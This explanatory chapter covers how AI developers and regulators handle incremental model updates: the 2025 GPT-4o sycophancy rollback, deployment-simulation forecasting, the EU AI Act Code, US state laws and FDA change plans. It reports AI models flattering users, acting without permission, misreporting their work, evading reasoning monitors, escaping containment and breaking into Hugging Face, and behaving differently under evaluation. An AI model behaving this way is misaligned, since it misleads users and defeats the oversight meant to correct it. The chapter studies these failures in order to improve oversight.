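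The A/B test deserved less weight than it got because OpenAI had trained this update on thumbs-up ratings and then used those ratings as one of the measures of success. Such a model should do well on that measure whether it earns the ratings with better answers or with flattery. A larger test would have made the result more precise but no more relevant. A measure that played no part in the training, such as how often the model corrected a user who was wrong, would have helped.

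According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI had also focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A user may like being told that a business plan is brilliant but feel differently after losing money on it.

### Five days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem. It started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

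This was a good emergency response. OpenAI still had the old version, controlled every copy of the new one, and took less than a week to notice the fault and withdraw the update. A full evaluation could not have produced a result that fast. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the update probably reached well over a hundred million people before OpenAI removed it. The rollout took about a day, which left almost no time to learn from the first users before everyone else got the model.

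How much would a slower rollout have helped? Let $N$ be the number of conversations a day, $r$ the share that go wrong because of the update, and $f$ the share of traffic on the new version. Users report a fraction $\rho$ of the failures, the developer recognises the problem after $k$ reports, and it then needs $D$ days to remove the update. The expected number of failures is roughly

$$F=\frac{k}{\rho}+f\,N\,r\,D.$$

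The first term does not contain $f$. If a developer needs a certain number of complaints to see a pattern, about that many people will have had a bad conversation by then, however slowly the developer releases the update. A staged rollout reduces only the second term, the failures that occur while staff investigate and remove the fault.

That saving can be large. Suppose a model handles ten million conversations a day and fails in 1 per cent of them, users complain about one failure in every hundred, and the developer notices the pattern after 200 complaints. With a full release, the developer notices after about five hours and 20,000 failures. If removal takes two days, another 200,000 failures follow. With 1 per cent of traffic, the same 20,000 failures take 20 days to accumulate, but only 2,000 more occur during removal. The developer gets this benefit only if it waits long enough before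 widening the release. If it widens the release after three days, it will have received about 30 complaints and concluded that nothing is wrong.

Flattery is a difficult case because the people it affects may like it, which makes $\rho$ small. In April 2025 the flattery was so exaggerated that many users noticed, but a milder version could have lasted much longer.

### What OpenAI promised, and what the rollback restored

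In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a new version before release. The company hadn't announced the April update beforehand because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". It listed among its lessons that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch", and promised to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

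This last lesson is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for not re-testing updates, which is that most of them change little. Nine days before the rollout began, OpenAI had published the version of its Preparedness Framework that ordinarily exempts the descendants of a harmless model from re-testing. The two documents deal with different dangers, and the April update may well have left the model's knowledge of weapons unchanged. But the company had expected a small change in behaviour and got a large one, so its expectations are weak evidence about the next update.

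OpenAI has kept at least its promise about documentation. Its *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for several incremental updates in October 2026. One of them, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers GPT-6.1 Terra and has sections on jailbreaks, mental health, hallucination and deception of users.

Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, agreed that the company should have tested for sycophancy. In Adler (2025), *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he also asked what such tests would have shown and whether the rollback had solved the problem.

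The second question matters because a rollback also restores the old version's faults. The version that OpenAI restored had also gone through a process without a sycophancy test. In the GPT-5 system card that August, the GPT-4o then in service still scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5's fast model. GPT-4o may have changed again between May and August, so the figure may not describe the restored version exactly. Still, it suggests that removing the April update had not reduced sycophancy to the level OpenAI later reached. A developer needs a score for the restored version and a standard to compare it with before calling the problem fixed, and OpenAI's accounts of the rollback include neither.

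### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has since worked on a way to get some of the information from a release without releasing anything. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, strip out identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
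2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of bad replies as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. If the new model goes on sale, grade its real conversations in the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

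Let $X$ be the new model and $Y$ the current one. The method measures $r_c(X\to Y)$, the rate of misbehaviour of type $c$ when $X$ continues conversations begun with $Y$, and uses it to estimate $r_c(X)$, the rate when people use $X$ itself.

The chatbot company in the running example could have done this in May, since it had thousands of conversations with the March model. Having both versions respond to the same 1,470 of them and grading the responses for flattery would have taken perhaps a day. The hospital would then have had its answer in June.

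The method's advantage over ordinary tests is that models do not seem to recognise it, so a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test has little opportunity to do so. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations, labelled 5.4 per cent of real ones, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and close to 100 per cent of traditional tests as evaluations.

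### How good the forecasts are

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden sexual content to lying about tool use. The median forecast of a misbehaviour's rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast was 15 cases in 100,000, the true rate would typically be 10 or 22.

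They compared the method with the test OpenAI already used for system cards and launch decisions, which consists of difficult prompts from real use that had made earlier models misbehave. For behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time and the difficult prompts 54 per cent, barely better than chance. OpenAI designed those prompts to put models under stress, and they may do that well, but a developer that takes a better score on them as a sign that users will see less misbehaviour will often be wrong.

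Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with simply carrying the old results forward, which means forecasting that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall on their main statistical measure ($p=0.66$). They had predicted in their preregistration that the simulation would do better.

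The old rate was a better forecast than the simulation mainly in categories where the rate had changed little, and a developer can't tell in advance which categories those are. In the nine categories where the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the old rate was the better forecast in six. In the other eleven, the simulation was better in eight. More than half of the tracked rates therefore changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, even though these are consecutive models in the same series.

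The new model may not account for all of that change. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more while a single model was deployed than between that model and its successor, partly because OpenAI adjusted system prompts and other settings. The results of a behaviour evaluation can therefore go out of date even if the weights do not change.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. For GPT-5.4 the forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product. Without them, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI regards this as an engineering problem and says it has fixed the most likely cause.

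Two features of the study make its results look slightly better than they are. In its summary, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered, but according to the paper they include an improvement made after the model's release. The researchers did fix the forecasts before looking at the real rates. The same grader also scored both the simulated and the real conversations, so if it misses half of a model's lies in both, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are too low.

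### Rare harms, new uses and long tasks

Replaying conversations can't reveal behaviour too rare to turn up in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a one in ten chance of appearing in a run of a million.

The replayed conversations all come from people who were talking to the old model, so they don't cover new uses. If the new model can control a computer or analyse a company's accounts and the old one could not, people will bring it tasks that nobody would have given its predecessor. The earlier replies in each conversation are also the old model's, and the replay adds only one new reply. If the new model is more flattering, it might encourage someone's delusion for an hour, but the replay would record only one reply, following milder ones from the old model. In preliminary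 experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the estimates, though that may not hold for harms that build up slowly.

Replay would nonetheless have had a good chance of catching the problem with the GPT-4o update, because the model's flattery was common and easy to see in single replies. OpenAI would have needed a grader that looked for flattery, or an automatic search broad enough to flag it as something new. The search has one known success, a retrospective test in which it found calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1, in simulated conversations with that model. The researchers acknowledge that one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence.

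Long agentic tasks are the hardest to replay. A programming agent may use tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and websites that have changed since. Letting an untested model use the real tools could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past examples of tool output and read-only access to some services. A third model, asked to tell real tasks from simulated ones, mistook simulated tasks for real ones 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5 per cent when it had them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

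That experiment used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. OpenAI ran a similar simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, and found about half as many signs of serious misalignment as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The method works less well when the new model approaches a task very differently, because the records then contain nothing close to the response it needs.

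Outsiders do not have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. About 64 per cent of the time, they could tell from that data which of two models would behave better. A hospital or a government institute could use this as a rough check, but not to verify a developer's claim about a small change.

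### The GPT-5.4 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports an early trial of these forecasts at an actual release. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 generate replies in recent GPT-5.2 conversations and estimated, for example, that 99.9534 per cent of its replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations in 100,000 replies. If the estimate is off by the typical factor of 1.5, the true figure lies between about 31 and 70. The estimate covers replies before any filtering, so users should see fewer violations.

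A rate like this is more useful to a customer than a score on prompts chosen for their difficulty, because the customer can multiply it by the number of replies they expect. OpenAI used it only as a check for regressions. It wrote that it would have investigated further if it had seen a more substantial deterioration in the most important categories, but it did not say how large that would have to be.

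OpenAI supplemented the forecasts with long simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, reported in the same card. Another model plays a difficult user, and the exchange develops with each reply, so these tests cover some of what a single replayed reply would miss. In the health results, the overall score hid a change that the hospital would want to know about before switching versions. GPT-5.4 scored almost the same as GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic medical conversations (62.6 per cent against 63.3), but it asked for missing information much less often, which was a weakness when a patient had left out something important.

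### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a point release because of its test results. The company had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the new version was expected to improve mainly at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI has not explained how it trained this version or whether it used the same base model, so it is unclear whether this was an incremental update in the strict sense.

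Most of what the public knows about the tests comes from Saachi Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name. The model acted without permission, misreported what it had done and tried to use outside tools in unsafe ways. One improvement was that it was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

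The improvement and the fault may well be connected. An agent that is denied access to something can stop, ask for permission, or look for a way around the restriction. Training that discourages stopping may encourage workarounds as well as asking. If so, the same training caused both, and both would have raised the model's score on a test of how many tasks it completed.

GPT-6 Astra's results would have been a poor guide to its successor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in a separate simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. Both results can be right, because staying within bounds in one setting does not guarantee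 it in another. A developer that carried the perfect score forward would be relying on a result that did not hold across settings even for the version tested.

In April 2025 OpenAI had given good numbers more weight than its testers' doubts. This time it cancelled a release over poor results on behaviour despite gains in ability, as it had promised to do. One cancellation can't establish that behaviour now always counts for as much. Releasing a less obedient agent would have been unusually hard to defend after a summer of security incidents and in the same month that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development.

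OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In the meantime it had briefly paused training of its most capable systems, resuming only after it cut off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the new system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising evaluations and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted its refusals in response.

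OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale with a fault of the same kind that sounds milder. OpenAI disclosed the fault and may have judged it small enough to accept. But without published limits, nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard its predecessor had failed or whether OpenAI had changed the standard.

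### When a rollback comes too late

A rollback restores the earlier model but does not undo the consequences of using the updated one. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make "meaningful life decisions" based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good. OpenAI's quick response on Monday did not help someone who had left a job or stopped taking medicine on the model's advice in the last week of April 2025. Similarly, rolling back an agent does not restore customer records it deleted or retract a secret it published.

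Some faults also escape notice for a long time. If a programming agent says it has tested its work when it hasn't, the user has no reason to complain until the software fails, perhaps months later, and may then blame something else. In the formula above, $\rho$ is then close to zero, so the number of failures before recognition becomes very large. To catch such faults, a developer needs to monitor the model's actions directly. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough, because GPT-6.2 Astra has become better at evading that kind of monitoring. According to Mowshowitz, monitors that also see its actions can for now still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

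A developer that publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, can't roll the release back, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. It therefore has to gather all of its evidence before release, and a light comparison that would suffice for a hosted product may not be enough.

Harm can also occur before there is a release to roll back. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its defences, and held back certain larger runs for longer. On 20 September, another model that was supposed to be working offline during training used a flaw in the network controls to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff stopped the run only about two and a half hours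 later. Contacting a chatbot is fairly harmless, but an agent inside a hospital's network could have done a great deal of damage in that time.

A small A/B test does not protect against this kind of event, because it begins after the model has been running inside the company for weeks. The developer must test a new version before giving it access to tools, and monitoring must be able to block an action while someone decides whether to allow it.

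### Systems that learn while people use them

Every check in the process, including rollback, depends on the new version staying the same long enough for someone to test it, but developers may eventually sell systems whose weights change during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the consequences with CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant that learns from which suggestions users accept or reject.

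CodeBot passes its tests and goes on sale. Over six months it talks to security researchers and gradually gets better at exploiting software flaws, which nobody intended. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them turn out to have legitimate reasons, so it learns to give way more often. It may also learn to recognise evaluators' formal style and behave more cautiously with people who write that way. All of this happens without an attacker or an update from the developer.

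The GPT-4o case resembles the second of these changes, with the learning done in one batch. OpenAI collected the ratings, trained a new version and released it, so it had a candidate to test and an earlier version to return to. If the model had learned from each rating as it came in, the flattery might have grown a little every day. OpenAI could have saved copies of the weights regularly, but it would have had to work out which copy predated the problem, and restoring that copy would have erased everything useful the model had learned since.

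Slow tests would also lose much of their value. In the running example, the chatbot had about 13 points of real headroom on the laboratory tasks. If learning in use raised its score by 2 points a week, then by the end of an eight-week evaluation of the March version, users would be talking to a model that scored 16 points higher than the one the experts had examined and was over the limit. Continuous testing would help only if the developer kept the tests out of what the model learns from, because otherwise the model might learn to pass them.

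The Initiative suggests drift limits, which would require a developer to measure how far the system has moved from its evaluated state and evaluate it again once it passes a set distance. It also proposes logs of what the system has learned, and designs that keep safety behaviour in a part of the model that does not change. Another option is to check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, which might take few enough resources to do after every batch of learning. Researchers don't yet have reliable tools for this, and nobody knows which measure of distance would give warning of a dangerous change. The Initiative notes that frontier models do not yet learn this way at scale, and does not expect them to for some time.

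## What the law requires when a model is modified

Drift limits are still a proposal, but the European Union and some American states already have rules for models that change between releases. These rules require developers to decide whether a model has changed enough to matter, and in some cases to justify that decision to a regulator. None of them requires developers to repeat every test after every update.

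### The same model or a new one

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models, which can competently do many different tasks. Companies with the most advanced models, those "with systemic risk", must also evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

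The Act does not specify when an updated model becomes a new one. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model starts with its large pre-training run, and everything the same company does to it afterwards is part of the same model. By this rule, DeepSeek's reasoning model and the model DeepSeek had already built on the same base count as one model, despite the large gains from reinforcement learning.

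Under the Commission's stricter draft rule, a company that modified its own model created a distinct model if the modification used more than about $3\times10^{21}$ operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The final version applies a compute test only when another company modifies the model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

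Under the final rule, an update never counts as a new model. The developer must still assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the model's life, including after release. The rule determines who is responsible for an update but not whether the old test results still hold.

Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into line with the Act. The guidelines extend this deadline to the model's entire life, so a company that released a model in spring 2025 and retrained it heavily in 2026 still has until August 2027 to bring the new version into line.

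If another company modifies a model, it takes on the duties of a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute:

$$C_{\text{modification}}>\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}.$$

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes an open model that took $3\times10^{25}$ operations to train. It would become the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning used more than $10^{25}$ operations. If it could not find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold would be a third of $10^{25}$. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level, and its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare most developers the burden.

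The test is a reasonable way to decide who has to file documents, but it is a poor measure of danger, because Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it for less than 20 cents. EU rules partly cover this gap through the original developer. If the developer follows the EU's code of practice, its safeguards should be able to withstand fine-tuning attacks.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives both April and July 2026 as dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but mentions no change to how updates are treated. It does describe a new rule about modifications to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. The high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, and a system already in service when they begin to apply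 will come under them only if its design changes significantly after that.

### When a developer must update its report

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can meet its duties for models with systemic risk. Before release, the company does a full risk assessment and sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, give the size of the safety margins and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold.

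The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include:

- one of the conditions named in the report has come true;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (such as its access to tools) have changed materially, for instance through further post-training or more thinking time;
- people use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different systems;
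- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
- new research casts doubt on the old tests or offers much better ones.

If the company deliberately makes a material change to a model, it must finish the new assessment and report before it releases the update. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it meets the Code's test for being "similarly safe or safer".

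The Code allows developers to carry results forward, since a full assessment need not duplicate earlier parts "that are still appropriate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the Code as requiring developers to go through the risk process before a significant update. Disputes will therefore be about which updates are significant and which old results are still appropriate.

The Code's triggers cover propensities as well as capabilities, whereas the companies' own triggers give most weight to capability. An update that makes a model more deceptive but no more capable can therefore require a new report. However, the Code is concerned with systemic risks, and the ones companies must always consider are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Ordinary flattery is not on that list, although companies must consider public mental health when they look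 for other risks. It could be argued either way whether an update like that of GPT-4o in April 2025, which made the model flatter users more, would require a new report.

Between full assessments, the company has to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points chosen in advance. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, thinking time or affordances. The lighter evaluations do not have to meet the Code's standard for full evaluations, for which the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days in most cases. If the results are worrying, the company must widen its assessment or repeat it in full.

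This avoids the circularity of OpenAI's rule on incremental updates if the company chooses a trigger that applies even when nobody suspects a change, such as every new set of weights. In the running example, an automated rerun in May would have revealed the rise to 38 per cent on the laboratory tasks, and the company would have struggled to argue that its March explanation still held. A company can still choose infrequent triggers, but it has to justify them to the AI Office.

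### Similarly safe or safer

The Code reduces a company's duties for a model that is no riskier than a safe reference model, the equivalent of the reference version in earlier sections. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. For example, a version trained for programming might be no riskier than the reference model for biological weapons but riskier for cyberattacks.

Three criteria apply to the reference and three to the new version. The examples in the table use the chatbot company's laboratory tasks.

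| Criterion | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The reference has completed a full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or was on the market before the Code appeared | The March model, fully assessed and reported | An unassessed April version, released on the strength of the March results |
| The company knows enough about the reference | Its own model | A competitor's model that it can only query through an API |
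| Nothing else suggests that the reference's risks are unacceptable | No incidents or new findings since March | In June, outsiders get the March model to complete 55 per cent of the tasks |
| The company foresees no materially different way for the new version to cause the harm | A warmer tone, with the same users and tools | A new ability to operate laboratory equipment |
| The new version scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error | 20 per cent in March and 19 in May | 20 per cent in March and 38 in May |
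| The company knows of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially | The same filters, and refusals that hold up in a new test | Equal scores, but successful jailbreaks rise from 2 in 100 to 9 |

The first criterion has a gap because a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody ever put it through the full process. A company could compare a new version with an old model that had undergone only limited testing, and the third criterion would be the only obstacle.

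A new version can fail the benchmark criterion by chance even if it is no more capable than the old one. Suppose the company uses ten benchmarks with 500 questions each, and both versions have identical abilities and answer about half the questions correctly. The difference between their scores on one benchmark then has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If the benchmarks are independent and the criterion has no allowance for error, the new version would score no higher than the old one on all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. An allowance of 6.3 points on each benchmark would let it pass 79 per cent of the time, but an allowance that large is hard to call negligible. With 20,000 questions per benchmark, an allowance of one point would give the same pass rate.

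The Code lets companies disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, but it gives no figure for how small a gain must be. It also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, which makes it harder for a harmless update to pass, while a larger allowance for minor gains makes it easier. A company whose benchmarks have few questions can't keep a wide safety margin and still pass harmless updates easily, so it needs more questions.

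The last criterion depends on what the company knows, and a company that tests little will know of few differences. The benchmark criterion limits this problem for capabilities, but does less for behaviour if the company's benchmarks measure only skills. Behaviour can worsen while skills improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at persisting with difficult tasks but worse at reporting honestly on its actions.

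If a version qualifies, the company does not have to use independent outside evaluators, give outsiders free access to study the model after release, or publish a summary of its Model Report. If the version qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly update. These exemptions remove outside checks when the company has judged its own model to be safe. In return, the company must explain to the AI Office how the model meets each criterion.

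If the reference turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped. That is a long time for a model that is already on sale, although the duty to respond to serious incidents continues. The Code does not say whether a version that had a shortened assessment can later serve as a reference. If it can, small increases in risk could add up over a series of updates.

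### The Code's standing and the Commission's powers

Signing the Code is voluntary. In August 2025, the Commission and the EU's AI Board approved it as an adequate way to show compliance, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing their practices with the Code. They can also expect more requests for information, including about modifications. The Commission focuses on whether companies that do sign follow the Code, and may take this into account when setting fines.

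The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce risks and restrict or recall a model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some questions concerned outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were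 among the recipients, and quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, who saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would sell products they had not tested enough.

On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a hosted model, a recall could work much like a rollback. But the guidelines treat all of a company's versions from one pre-training run as a single model, so the Commission would have to specify whether the company could go back to an earlier version or had to withdraw every version.

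### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A model pre-trained with $9\times10^{25}$ operations would be below the threshold, but the law would cover it if the developer used another $2\times10^{25}$ operations for reinforcement learning.

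A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. In the report, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The chatbot company's rule that only a new base model counts might satisfy this requirement, even though it would exempt every update the company makes. Unlike a purely voluntary policy, the published framework is legally binding on a large developer, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

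In California, an update that falls below the developer's own threshold does not need a new public report. The developer must still report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also review its framework every year. The rule against misleading statements could affect how developers use old results. If a company knew that an update had made its model much better at planning a biological attack, it would be risky to keep presenting the March result as describing the current model. The rule would not cover an outdated figure for flattery, which is not a catastrophic risk.

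New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it largely in line with California's law, including the required reports on new and substantially modified models, so developers have much the same freedom to decide which updates count as substantial. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits, which review past decisions and do not by themselves delay an update until somebody has tested it. If a developer updates its model every ten weeks, a yearly audit will cover about five versions, and the oldest may have been out of service for months. The auditor can examine how the company decided that each version needed no new evaluation, but can check that decision properly only if the company kept the old weights, settings and test results. An annual audit is therefore most useful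 for finding a company that repeatedly applies its own rules too loosely.

### How OpenAI applies these rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves as the safety framework required by California's SB 53 and as a public summary of the one required by the EU Code. It commits the company to document why a model's risks are acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold".

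This commitment gives the company a way to check its belief that an update is small. The chatbot company could reuse the list of invalidating events from its safety case for the May update. Staff could compare each proposed update with the list and would have to reopen the assessment if any condition applied. OpenAI does not publish its conditions in the framework, so customers can't make this comparison themselves.

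OpenAI's wording on updates is looser than the Code's in several places:

| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of changes that require a new report | Material changes in capabilities, propensities or affordances | Material changes in capabilities, or new uses and integrations that materially increase risk |
| Six-monthly review | The company sends an updated report, with exceptions | The company decides whether to update the report |
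| Exception for an unchanged model | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |
| Lighter evaluations | The company runs them at appropriate trigger points | The company "may from time to time" run them, for example when it releases an updated model |

The differences matter most when an update changes a model's behaviour. If an update made a model more deceptive but no more capable, the Code would not let OpenAI skip the six-monthly report on the ground that nothing had changed, but the exception in OpenAI's public framework seems to allow this. That framework is only a summary, and the full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may be stricter. OpenAI also commits to update a report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risks has been undermined, which could cover a change in behaviour.

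The framework also gives no explicit test for when a model is "substantially modified", although California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they decide this. Its examples of material change come closest, but OpenAI gives them for models covered by the EU's AI Act. OpenAI could fix this in a few sentences, for instance by committing to publish a report for every update that raises a score by more than a stated amount or weakens a safeguard.

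Other companies can start from a safety framework template that METR (2025) has released into the public domain. It has sections on similarly safe models and on updating reports.

### Approval in advance for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed method for software that changes after approval. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again for each one.

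For example, the manufacturer of software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina might want to retrain it as more photographs become available. The table shows the three parts of the manufacturer's plan, using invented figures, and what the chatbot company might write for its own updates.

| Part of the plan | Eye software | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of changes | Retraining on photographs from two additional camera models | Training for tone on reviewed conversations, with the same base model and tools |
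| Modification protocol | Test on 2,000 unseen photographs, and release only if the software finds at least 90 per cent of cases and clears at least 90 per cent of healthy eyes | Rerun the laboratory tasks and jailbreaks, and compare 1,470 conversations per version for flattery |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, such as worse results for some patients, and how the tests address them | Possible effects on dangerous skills, refusals and flattery, separately and together |

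The protocol also sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software and introduce the update. If a version fails the agreed test, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A different kind of change may require a new application. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so the manufacturer could not use the plan to turn its eye software into a test for brain tumours.

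The law also protects against gradual drift. A company that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one must use the version that the FDA originally authorised, not a version the manufacturer later changed under its plan.

Much of this could work for general-purpose models. A developer can describe the kinds of update it expects to make, choose tests and pass marks before training, and agree not to release a version that fails. Setting the pass marks early is particularly useful because a company that already has a finished model and a release date will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The plan would also spare the developer repeated paperwork for changes, such as quantization, that pass the agreed tests.

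The limits arise mainly because people use chatbots for so many things. Eye software has one task, and doctors can establish whether a patient has the disease. A chatbot may help with homework in one conversation and computer security in the next, and its developer cannot list every use or agree on a correct answer for each. Some users also try to defeat its safeguards, so a pass mark that is adequate now may be too low a few months later.

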